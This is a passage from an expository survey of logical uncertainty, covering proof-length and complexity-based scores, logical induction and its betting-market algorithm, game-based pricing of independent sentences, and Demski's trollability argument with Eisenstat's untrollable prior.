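Equivalent sentences can get different scores. If the search has found a 10-bit proof of S and a 14-bit proof of "S and S", then S scores 0.83 and "S and S" scores 0.56. Also, if the search has found a proof of "S and R" but has not yet derived S from it, "S and R" scores above ½ while S stays at ½.

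A sentence's score can also stay close to ½ after the search finds a proof, because real proofs are much longer than 14 bits. A single 1,000-bit proof would raise the score above ½ by only about 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. Making e smaller only increases the length beyond which proofs hardly count. With e = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a 900-bit proof gives a score of almost exactly 1, but a 1,100-bit proof still gives almost exactly ½.

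If the score instead jumped to 1 or 0 as soon as the search proved or disproved the sentence, it would only record the search's results. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar rule that assigns 1 to every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. They reject it for the same reason they reject convergence as a standard.

Before the search finds anything, the score carries no information about the sentence. Each of the ten sentences about the digit of π scores ½, for a total of 5, even though only one can be true. Goldbach's conjecture scores ½ no matter how many even numbers have been found to satisfy it, and so does a new conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues want a program to detect that two claims about a calculation's output exclude each other before it can run the calculation, but a score that counts only finished proofs cannot do this.

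### Why proof length is a poor measure of distance

If PA is consistent, no computable function can bound the length of a theorem's shortest PA proof based on the length of the theorem, so a builder cannot safely assume that short theorems have fairly short proofs. Suppose every theorem of k symbols had a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and a program could compute f. We could then test whether any sentence of k symbols was a theorem by checking every string of up to f(k) symbols to see if it was a proof. This would decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which no program can do.

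For every computable function, therefore, some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the function's value at the theorem's length. A search can show that a sentence has no proof of fewer than a million symbols, and finding a proof gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But if the search has neither proved nor refuted the sentence, no general method gives an upper limit, and there may be no proof at all.

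The length of the shortest proof also depends on the axioms. Any theorem has a one-line proof if we make it an axiom. Adding an independent sentence as an axiom can also greatly shorten the proofs of sentences that were already theorems. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a general result of this kind in 1971. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom is one example.

Adding Con(PA) to the axioms of PA shortens the proofs of some theorems of PA by more than any given computable function allows. To see why, let X be any sentence. With the extra axiom, "Con(PA) or X" follows in one step. Suppose some computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in PA could be, whenever PA has one. A program could then decide whether PA proves "Con(PA) or X" by checking every proof up to the limit. But PA proves that sentence exactly when PA with the negation of Con(PA) added proves X. This second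 theory contains PA and is consistent if PA is, so no program can decide what it proves, and therefore no such function exists.

Proof length also depends on the rules of proof. Most systems let us prove a lemma once and use it many times. In a system without lemmas, we may have to repeat the lemma's proof at every use, and if that proof depends on other lemmas, the repetitions multiply. For some theorems of pure logic, removing lemmas increases the length of the shortest proof from a few pages to a length given by a tower of exponentials. Two measures based on different proof systems can therefore rank the same theorems in a different order.

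Even in a fixed system, a proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Let N be the product of two secret 400-digit primes, p and q, where p ends in 7. Consider the sentence "p × q = N", with all three numbers written out in digits, and the sentence "N has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than N that ends in 7". Working out the multiplication proves the first, and a few more lines prove the second, so the two proofs are almost equally long. A computer can find the first proof in a moment by multiplying the primes given in the sentence, but the second sentence contains only N, and nobody knows a practical way to find its factors with an ordinary computer.

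### Complexity as a sign of unprovability

Gregory Chaitin's 1974 approach measures the complexity of a sentence instead of the length of its proof. The program-size complexity H(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

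Chaitin proved that for every sound theory of arithmetic with axioms that a computer can check, there is a number M such that the theory proves no sentence of the form "H(x) > m" when m is greater than M. The proof uses a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one of "H(x) > m" for some x, and then prints x. The program has to contain m, which takes on the order of log m bits, and the rest of it has a fixed size, so for large m the whole program is shorter than m bits. If it printed a string x, H(x) would be smaller than m, and the theory would have proved a false sentence.

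These sentences are nearly always true. At most 2^999,980 programs have 999,980 bits or fewer, so they can print at most about one in a million of the million-bit strings. For a string x made by a million coin tosses, "H(x) > 999,980" is therefore true with probability about 0.999999. But a program that searches for proofs in PA fits into a million bits, so PA cannot prove the sentence for any x. The sentence's value should therefore be close to 1 if it stands for the chance of truth and 0 if it stands for the chance of a proof.

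Chaitin suggested a more general principle, that the theorems of a theory cannot be much more complex than the theory itself. This is false if complexity means H. PA proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every number n, and the complexity of these theorems has no upper limit, because n can be as complex as we like. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, therefore subtract the length of the sentence and use

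δ(x) = H(x) − |x|,

where |x| is the number of symbols in x and H also counts symbols of the same alphabet. They prove that for each sound theory of this kind there is a number N such that no theorem has a δ above N. Any sentence with a higher δ would be unprovable.

Grenet (2018), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrects a mistake in the version of δ that first translates sentences into bits. The original definition rounds up the number of bits per symbol before multiplying by the length. With an alphabet of 15 symbols, rounding up gives 4 bits per symbol instead of about 3.91, an error of about 93 bits for a sentence of 1,000 symbols. Grenet rounds only after multiplying, and shows that the main results still hold with small changes to the proofs.

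The limit on δ comes from grammar rather than provability. Grenet proves it by describing a program that reads a formula followed by an end marker, checks that the formula is grammatical, and prints it. The formula serves as its own description, so H exceeds the formula's length by at most a fixed amount. Grenet notes that this holds for all grammatical formulas. It therefore applies to 0 = 1 and Con(PA) as well as to the theorems, and no sentence has a δ much above the limit.

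Calude and Jürgensen leave open whether any independent sentence has a low δ. Adding "and 0 = 0" to Con(PA) a million times produces such a sentence. The result is still independent of PA and is millions of symbols long, but a short program can print it, so its δ is far below 0. Adding more copies lowers δ further.

They also claim that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to 0 as n grows. They count theorems as a share of all strings of n symbols, including ungrammatical ones. The share of strings with a δ below any fixed limit tends to 0, so the share that are theorems does too. They then argue that the share that are true sentences stays above a fixed positive number.

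The two halves of this argument rely on incompatible assumptions. The first relies on the limit on δ. Since that limit covers every grammatical formula, the share of strings that are sentences must also tend to 0. The second uses sentences that can quote any string by adding only a few symbols. In a language that allowed this, easy theorems such as "H(x) ≥ 0" would exist for every string x, and some of them would violate the limit on δ.

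In an ordinary language for PA, the share of true sentences that are provable does not tend to 0. For every sentence X, "0 = 0 or X" is a theorem k symbols longer than X, for some fixed k, so there are at least as many theorems of length n as sentences of length n − k. If the language has 15 symbols, there are at most 15ⁿ sentences of length n, so the number of sentences cannot keep growing by larger and larger factors as n increases. Therefore, at infinitely many lengths, theorems make up at least some fixed positive share of all sentences, and at least that share of the true ones.

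A sound version of the result would not give a usable score either. No program can compute H, because we can never rule out that some shorter program, still running, will eventually print the string. Since a short program can add or remove the word "not", a sentence and its negation have almost the same δ, even when one of them is a theorem. Grenet defines a wider class of measures that keep the main properties of δ, but each depends only on a sentence's length and program-size complexity, so two sentences that match in both get the same value, whatever the theory proves about them. We could also infer little about Goldbach's conjecture from a frequency for all sentences of length n, since nobody chose the conjecture by drawing symbols at random.

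### Probabilities from a prover's partial knowledge

*On Learning to Prove* starts from the way mathematicians look for proofs. They weigh evidence for and against a conjecture, use analogies with physics, and reason as if some mathematical facts were random before writing out a formal proof. A program that worked this way would need degrees of belief to guide its search. It could not assign equal degrees of belief to all equivalent sentences, because it would need a finished prover to identify them.

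The paper assigns the probabilities to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's descriptions of possible worlds. A description of depth 1 states which kinds of individual exist. In a language with one predicate F, there are three possibilities: everything is F, nothing is F, or some things are F and others are not. A description of depth 2 also states how each kind of individual can be related to others, and each further level adds another layer of relations. Every sentence is equivalent to a list of descriptions of some depth, joined by "or", and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

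Some of the descriptions are contradictory, and no program can always recognise them. The list for a theorem must include every consistent description of the chosen depth, but it may leave out contradictory ones. If the prover has unknowingly put a weight of 0.1 on contradictory descriptions that the list omits, the theorem has the value 0.9. An obvious truth has the value 1 because its list contains every description. Expanding the descriptions to a greater depth reveals more of the contradictions, so the prover can move weight from the contradictory descriptions to others.

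This makes a prover's ignorance explicit while keeping additivity, since the descriptions exclude one another. But the number of descriptions grows extremely fast. A language with a single two-place relation has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, candidate descriptions of depth 2, although many are contradictory. The method is therefore a thought experiment about how a prover might learn, and nobody could run it unmodified on arithmetic.

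*On Learning to Prove* also describes an alternative that models what an agent can do with the rules of a proof system. It cites work by Thomas Icard on bounded reasoning in decision problems, and by Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper on reasoners limited to proofs of a certain length. If a prover chooses its inference rules at random, a sentence's value can be the probability that the prover proves it.

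Suppose a proof needs three particular steps in order, and on each attempt the prover has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing the correct next step. If wrong choices only waste time, the chance of finishing is about 0.02 after three attempts, 0.47 after ten and 0.91 after twenty. If the chance of choosing correctly were 1 in 100, the proof would be just as long, but the chance of finishing within twenty attempts would be only about 0.001. The chance of finishing therefore depends on how hard the proof is to find, which length alone does not show.

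The values of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1, since the prover may fail to prove either. The same is true of degrees of support, but here the uncertainty is about what the prover will do, not which premises to accept. A builder can estimate the values by running the prover many times, which works well for sentences it often proves.

For an open conjecture, however, every run so far has failed. A thousand failures suggest that a single run has less than about a 0.3% chance of success, but if the prover has also failed a thousand times to refute the conjecture, the same limit applies to its negation. Estimating which of the two is more likely to be provable would require the prover's record on other sentences and some way to tell which of those sentences are relevant.

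## Predicting which sentences will be proved: logical induction

A prover that has failed on one conjecture for years will have settled thousands of other sentences, and some of those results may be evidence about the conjecture. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that learns from such results without anyone specifying in advance which sentences are relevant to which. The algorithm treats the value of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A sequence of prices is called a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk, and the algorithm's prices must meet this requirement.

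Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example where such prices would help. The program FairBot plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. With a limit on proof length, its search ends with either a proof or no answer. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before it has a proof, and Levine suggests that a logical inductor could supply it.

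### The market and its traders

A deductive process lists the theorems of T day by day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 each day, and anyone may buy or sell shares in a sentence at that day's price.

The simplest way to settle the bets would be to pay out when a proof appears. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes such bets. Alice stakes 50 units that Bob will have no proof of some proposition by a deadline, and Bob stakes 10 that he will. These odds imply a 10/60, or 1 in 6, chance that Bob will have a proof. If Charlie stakes 50 units against Alice's 50 that he will have a proof, the implied chance is 1 in 2. The odds therefore depend on who is searching for a proof as well as on the proposition. In a market that settled bets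 this way, shares in Con(PA) and in its negation would both be worthless, because PA proves neither.

A logical inductor instead values shares by the worlds that are still plausible. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if every sentence on that day's list is true in it and it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", but it need not follow any other rule of logic. Early on, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is both 7 and 8 in some plausible worlds. These worlds stop being plausible only when the list contains theorems that exclude this.

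Suppose that a share in Con(PA) costs 20 cents and a share in its negation costs 30 cents. A trader who buys ten shares of each pays $5. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth $10 and the trader has gained $5, even though PA will never prove either sentence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that valuing shares this way lets unprovable sentences have prices above 0 and makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1.

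A trader is a program that writes orders each day for finitely many sentences. The size of an order may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but it must change continuously with them. For example, a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying one share to selling one when the price reaches 50 cents, but it can move gradually from buying to selling as the price rises from 49.9 to 50 cents. An efficient trader writes its orders for day n within a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as 10n³.

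A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world that is plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose a market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence appears on the list on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak form of the rule against sure losses. Hacking had objected that a bettor is not at fault for losing to someone who knows more. The criterion deals with a similar worry by limiting how much computing the trader may do.

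### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm begins with a list of all efficient traders. No program can always determine whether another program is efficient, but we can pair every program with every polynomial time limit and stop each run at its limit. The list then includes every efficient trader. On day n, the algorithm uses only the first n traders.

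The algorithm next caps the traders' losses, since otherwise one trader's large losses could offset another's gains. It makes copies of each trader that can lose at most $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could take a copy past its limit in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down.

This scaling has to be gradual. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm with a simpler rule that cancels any order the trader can't afford, but orders can then change abruptly with the price, and there may be no suitable price. Suppose a buyer always wants two shares of a sentence, a seller always wants to sell one and a half, and neither may lose more than $1. Above 50 cents, the buyer can't afford two shares and drops out, so the combined order is to sell. At 50 cents or below, the combined order is to buy. With gradual scaling, the buyer purchases 1/p shares at any price p above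 50 cents, and the two orders balance at about 67 cents.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader by taking a weighted sum. For instance, if the copy of the k-th trader that can lose at most b dollars has weight 2^−(k+b), the combined trader can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, its losses would have some limit, and a copy with a high enough cap would trade exactly as it does. The combined trader would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited gains, so it would exploit the market too.

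The last step is to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. Consider a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This rule is a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0 for each sentence, and none of these can make money in any world.

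On day n, the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader's orders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to at most $1. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. Each day's list covers only the finitely many sentences in the combined trader's orders, and every other sentence has price 0.

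### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues informally that such prices should be good estimates. If an efficient method can find a pattern in which sentences are provable and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market. The provability induction theorem makes one case precise. If an efficient program lists theorems S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on without end, the price of Sₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the program lists refutable sentences instead, the price approaches 0.

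To see why, suppose the price of Sₙ on day n falls below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader waits for this to happen and buys one share. It then makes no more purchases until the theorem appears on the deductive process's list, when the share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader has gained at least 5 cents, and it starts again. It never has more than $1 at risk and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader in the full proof buys a fraction of a share that grows as the price falls.)

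The trader has to wait because the definition of exploitation limits its paper losses. Suppose the proof of Sₙ appears only on day 2ⁿ, and a trader buys a share every day at 50 cents. By day 1,024 it has spent $512, and only ten of the proofs have appeared. In a world where the other sentences it bet on are all false, it has lost $502. If such worlds remain plausible, its paper losses keep growing, and it does not count as exploiting the market even though every share will eventually be worth $1.

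Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although PA cannot prove that it always does. PA can prove it for any particular input from a record of the run. Suppose the run on input n takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰⁸ steps for input 10. The price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. The sum of the prices of the three separate sentences, "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2", also approaches 1, even if nothing shows which of them is true.

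In a comment on Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, explains how prices can reflect an analogy between two areas of mathematics. Suppose an efficient program lists pairs of sentences, one from each area, that are hard to settle but usually both true or both false. The prices of the two sentences in the n-th pair come close together on day n, except where a difference between them improves predictions. Mike Shulman replies that few of the analogies mathematicians use would fit into such neat lists of pairs.

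Day n is an arbitrary deadline. If one program lists theorems efficiently, another can list them two at a time, or n² at a time, and the theorem applies to the faster list too. But the theorem gives no guarantee about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to 0. The same is true of any change that affects only finitely many days.

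### The price of a digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms. An efficient program can write out these sentences, but as far as anyone knows, no efficient program can predict which are true.

If a list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 1/10. Pseudorandom here means that one sentence in ten is true in the long run, both in the whole list and in every infinite selection an efficient program can make from it, even if the program uses the market's prices. Nobody has proved that the digits of π behave this way, so applying the result to them requires assuming that they do.

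If the prices stayed at 12 cents or more, a trader could sell shares, keeping its unsettled sales small enough to limit its risk. On average it would pay out 10 cents on each share and take in at least 12, so its gains would grow without limit. If the prices stayed below 8 cents, a trader could buy instead. If some efficient rule picked out sentences that were true more often than the rest, the prices of those sentences would have to rise.

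So an inductor can keep the price near 1/10 for a very long time before a proof moves it to 1 or 0. The sentence about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit should also have a price close to 1/10, if the inductor has learned the pattern by the time the sentence comes up for trading. But the theorem does not guarantee this, because it would still hold if we put the sentence fifth on the list, whatever its price on day 5.

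### Sentences about proofs, consistency and halting

PA can express claims about proofs and programs, so an inductor for PA also prices them. The table gives the main results Garrabrant and colleagues prove. In each row, an efficient program writes out the list, f is any computable function, and ZFC is the usual theory of sets.

| The n-th sentence on the list | Condition | Its price on day n approaches |
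|---|---|---|
| No proof of 0 = 1 in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer | PA is consistent | 1 |
| No proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC has f(n) symbols or fewer | ZFC is consistent | 1 |
| The n-th theory is inconsistent | All the theories are inconsistent | 1 |
| The n-th program halts | All the programs halt | 1 |
| The n-th program halts | PA proves of each program that it never halts | 0 |
| The n-th program halts within f(n) steps | None of the programs ever halts | 0 |

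In every row, PA either proves all the sentences or refutes all of them, so the results follow from provability induction. The function f can grow as fast as we like, because the sentence only has to name f(n) and nobody has to compute it.

Con(PA) has no limit on proof length, and its price approaches neither 1 nor 0, because an inductor's prices are non-dogmatic in the limit.

These results also help show how far a logical inductor is a provability measure. It belongs to that family because its prices depend on truth only through what the deductive process lists. But, as with any non-dogmatic coherent function, neither the price of A nor the price of Prov(A), the sentence saying that PA proves A, is the probability that A has a proof.

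The sentence "A has a proof in PA of at most f(n) symbols" avoids this problem. PA can settle it by a finite check, and its price behaves like a reasonable estimate of whether such a proof exists. If an efficient program lists sentences that all have proofs within the limit, these prices approach 1, and if none of the listed sentences is a theorem, they approach 0. If a quarter of the sentences have such proofs and no efficient rule picks out which, the prices approach 0.25. The price of this sentence is therefore a better estimate of the chance of a proof than the price of A.

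### The prices after unlimited time

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limits also form a coherent probability function. If PA proves A and B incompatible, but the price of "A or B" settled 5 cents below the combined price of A and B, a trader could keep buying "A or B" and selling A and B separately. In every plausible world the payouts on these shares would eventually cancel out, leaving a profit of about 5 cents on each round.

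The limit is also non-dogmatic. Suppose PA does not refute S, but the price of S tends to 0. A trader with $1 buys a share of S when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but it collects more and more shares. Some world in which S is true always remains plausible, and in that world the trader's wealth has no upper limit. The price of S therefore cannot tend to 0.

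Garrabrant and colleagues also show that if PA does not refute S, the limiting price of S is at least C × 2^−κ(S), where κ(S) is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints S. The variant of Demski's method that draws random programs has a similar lower bound, but for logical induction the constant C depends on the inductor and may be extremely small.

We can also condition an inductor on a new axiom. Each day, we set the new price of a sentence S by dividing the price of "S and Con(PA)" by the price of Con(PA) and capping the result at 1. These prices form a logical inductor for PA with Con(PA) added. We need the cap because early prices may break the rules of probability. If "S and Con(PA)" cost 12 cents on some day when Con(PA) cost 1 cent, the ratio would be 12.

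### Why every day's prices contain errors

A program can compute an inductor's prices for every day, even though no program can compute a coherent function for PA. This is possible because the prices become coherent only in the limit, which the daily prices approach but no program can compute. Each theorem's price eventually approaches 1, but on any particular day the algorithm's list covers only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems still have the price 0.

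A larger list would not remove the errors, because the argument that does not use additivity applies to each day's prices. For each day n, there is a sentence Gₙ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Gₙ is therefore true if its price that day is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so any price is on the wrong side of 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price on day n of Gₙ, the sentence "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 50 cents", approaches exactly 50 cents. If the price stayed clearly lower, traders would buy because Gₙ would be a theorem, and if it stayed clearly higher, they would sell. Orders have to vary continuously with price, because a trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would leave the market with no price at which to settle. Provability induction does not apply to these sentences, since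 no efficient program can keep identifying, by day n, which of them are theorems.

### How long it takes

Since the limit is a coherent function for PA, no program can compute a bound on the prices' error that shrinks to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues had earlier rejected convergence alone as a standard, and the criterion requires more. The price of Sₙ has to be good by day n for all large enough n, but the prices can still be arbitrary for as long as anyone is likely to run the program.

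We can limit how much a pattern-spotting trader earns before the prices adjust, but not when it earns the money. With the weights given above, the combined trader gains at most $1, and the other copies lose at most $2 in total. A copy of the 100th trader that can lose at most $1 has the weight 2⁻¹⁰¹, so it can gain at most 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars. If it earned one cent per purchase, it could make about 8 × 10³² profitable purchases, and any length of time may pass between them.

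The algorithm is also far too slow to run. A search through every combination of prices for 20 sentences, to the nearest cent, would have to check about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices for a single day, and each check involves every plausible combination of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Nobody can direct the algorithm to work on a particular conjecture, either. Corfield objects to this in another comment on Yuan's post, because he finds a mathematician's reasons for believing a conjecture among the most interesting parts of the subject.

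Limiting the traders much more severely gives a test that a computer can run. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies such a test to language models. A model gives probabilities for related claims, and the test searches for a set of bets on at most k of them that makes a profit whatever the truth. For a fixed k, the search takes time polynomial in the number of claims, while checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two question formats, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

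Training a model against such a trader cut the profit from negation bets by a factor of about 100, but half the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewards calibration fixed this. Without such a term, traders of this kind can enforce consistency but not accuracy. For example, they can't profit from a model that gives "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7" the value 0.91 and each of the other nine digits 0.01, because the values add up to 1. A trader in a logical inductor can learn from how earlier digits turned out, so it could profit from repeated predictions like this.

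### A market for sentences that no proof settles

The criterion only loosely constrains where the price of an independent sentence settles. The limit must be coherent and lie strictly between 0 and 1, but an inductor can meet the criterion whether its price for Con(PA) settles at 0.001 or 0.999. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh trace this kind of problem to two features of logical induction. It makes no special use of the link between "some number has F" and the sentences "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on. It also depends on a theory chosen in advance and gives no reason to trust that theory. They would prefer an explanation in which we trust formal theories because they make money in the market.

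A rule that pays out on a sentence according to whether it holds among the numbers up to t, and lets t grow, can converge to the wrong answer. The sentence "some number x is at least as large as every number y" is false, yet it holds among the numbers up to t for every t, because t itself is such an x. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that no other computable payout rule can converge to the truth for all sentences with four alternating layers of "some" and "every". In fact, no computable rule can do so even for all sentences with two layers, because truth for such sentences is not computable in the limit.

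They propose instead that a share should give its holder the right to play a game, adapted from one that Hintikka used to explain the meaning of "some" and "every". A Verifier tries to show that the sentence is true, and a Falsifier tries to show that it is false. For "some number has F", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers and must defend the claim that at least one of them has F. For "every number has F", the Falsifier names the set, and the Verifier must defend the claim that all of them do. The players continue until they reach a claim that a finite calculation can check, and the Verifier wins $1 if that claim is true.

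In the game for "some x is at least as large as every y", the Falsifier can wait for the Verifier to name numbers and then name a larger one, so a competent Falsifier always wins. To win the game for Con(PA), the Falsifier has to name a finite set of numbers that includes the code of a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, no such code exists, and the Verifier can't lose. This gives traders a reason to pay close to $1 for Con(PA), which neither PA nor the logical induction criterion provides.

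However, the price now depends on whether programs can find winning moves, and is no longer a probability of truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders do not always have an incentive to bet a sentence's price up to the probability they give it. They connect the price with constructivism, the view that we can assert that something exists only if we can find it.

It can therefore differ from provability in the other direction too. PA proves the sentence "for every n there is an m such that every program of at most n bits that ever halts does so within m steps" by induction, since there are only finitely many programs of each length. In the game, the Falsifier names n and the Verifier has to answer with a large enough m. For any program that plays the Verifier, some Falsifier can win by choosing a large n, because a program much shorter than n bits can compute the Verifier's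 answer m, run for more than m steps and then halt. So a share in this theorem may be worth very little to a trader that has to play the game.

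## Testing how the values respond to new proofs and to patterns

Most guarantees for these constructions describe their values after unlimited time. To judge a measure after a finite time, a builder can give it theorems in different orders and check the values it assigns to sentences whose answers look random and to undecided sentences that are logically related.

### Learning that one sentence implies another

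In "Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory" (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a way to learn from a new derivation. The problem he addressed arises with Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known since 1859 to turn slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. This looked like strong evidence for general relativity, but the observation was already certain, so conditioning on it could not raise the theory's value.

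Garber answered that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, that the theory implies the observation. For each pair of sentences A and B, he added a new basic sentence, "A implies B", which means that B follows logically from A. The reasoner must accept that B is true if A and "A implies B" both are, but otherwise has to recognise only the tautologies that a truth table can check. "A implies B" can then have a value between 0 and 1 until someone finds the derivation. Suppose a theory has the value 0.2, and the chance that it implies the observation is 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. Finding the derivation raises the theory's value to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43.

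### How true theorems can mislead

Bayes' rule specifies how to respond to a proof, but not which proofs to look at. Demski argues in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which true theorems to show a reasoner can move its values almost anywhere. The simplest version of the argument, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, uses the ordinary conditional, where "A implies B" means only "not-A or B".

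We take a sentence A that the measure has not settled, update the measure on a series of true theorems, and record the value of A after each one. We then repeat the test with theorems chosen to push A the other way. The measure fails if we can push the value of A as close as we like to both 0 and 1, or if some order of theorems keeps the value from converging.

Suppose A is Con(PA) and B says that some distant digit of π is even. The reasoner gives A the value 1/2, and gives B the value 1/2 whether or not A is true. "A and B" and "A and not-B" therefore each have the value 1/4, and not-A has 1/2. An adversary, whom Demski calls a "troll", computes the digit, finds that it is even, and gives the reasoner a proof of "A implies B". PA proves this conditional because the digit is even. The proof rules out "A and not-B", which leaves 1/4 for A and 1/2 for not-A. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers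 the value of A to 1/3.

The odds of A have halved. Repeating this with a second digit lowers the value to 1/5, a third lowers it to 1/9, and after ten digits it is 1/1,025. To raise the value, the troll proves conditionals that start with not-A, each of which doubles the odds of A. Six of these raise the value from 1/9 to 8/9.

The troll never lies. If it had proved only B, the value of A would have stayed at 1/2, and A's value returns to 1/2 if the reasoner later works out all the digits. But the troll can always move on to digits the reasoner hasn't worked out yet.

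The trick works on any computable measure that obeys the truth-table rules and gives no theorem the value 0. If every theorem had a value above 1/2 given A, every refutable sentence would have a value below 1/2. The measure would then separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So the troll can always find a theorem B with a value of at most 1/2 given A. (If the program calculates values only to a stated accuracy, the troll can still find a B with a value below 0.51, say, but needs a few more theorems.) When A is independent of PA, the troll can alternate between the two kinds of conditional and make the value rise and fall forever.

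It is often sensible to lower the value of A after learning that it has a surprising consequence. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which the axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns of this may reasonably trust the axiom less. Lowering the value becomes a problem when the reasoner is shown only one kind of consequence.

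Demski worries less about an adversary than about a reasoner's own proof search, which might happen to find theorems in a misleading order. One reader pointed out that the value would only move within a limited range if the search always found a matching conditional for not-A immediately after each one for A. However, nothing guarantees that order. The problem also affects sentences that PA can settle, because their values may be badly wrong until the search finds the proof.

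Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches an argument that a reasoner can't protect itself by allowing for how the theorems were chosen, as someone estimating the colours in a ball pit should allow for a guide who shows only the red balls. After proofs of "A implies B₁", "A implies B₂", ..., "A implies Bₙ", the odds of A are its original odds times the probability, given A, that B₁ to Bₙ are all true. Suppose the troll goes through all the theorems of PA. If that probability stayed above some positive number, a theory drawn at random from the prior would have a positive chance of being a completion of PA, which is impossible for a computable prior. The odds therefore tend to 0, even if the troll follows a simple, predictable list and the reasoner has far more computing power.

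Demski had hoped to do better by conditioning on "PA proves S" instead of on S itself, because a reasoner planning ahead would endorse updating that way. The same kind of troll defeats this version. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called his choice of that model for a reasoner with limited resources "highly questionable".

### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that passes the test, and *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes it. The prior draws sentences one after another, using weights μ that give every sentence a positive chance of being drawn, and discards any that a truth table shows to be inconsistent with the sentences already kept. So far, this is Demski's prior with a weaker consistency check.

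The new approach treats the random sequence as a guess about the order in which theorems will arrive. When the nth theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on its being the nth sentence in the sequence. The value of A is then the chance that A eventually enters the sequence if the draws continue from the theorems seen so far.

This is still Bayes' rule, but it takes account of a theorem's position as well as its truth. In the small theory with the axiom "A implies B", conditioning on the axiom gave A the value 1/3, while putting the axiom in the collection before the first draw gave 3/8, which is also the value Eisenstat's update gives.

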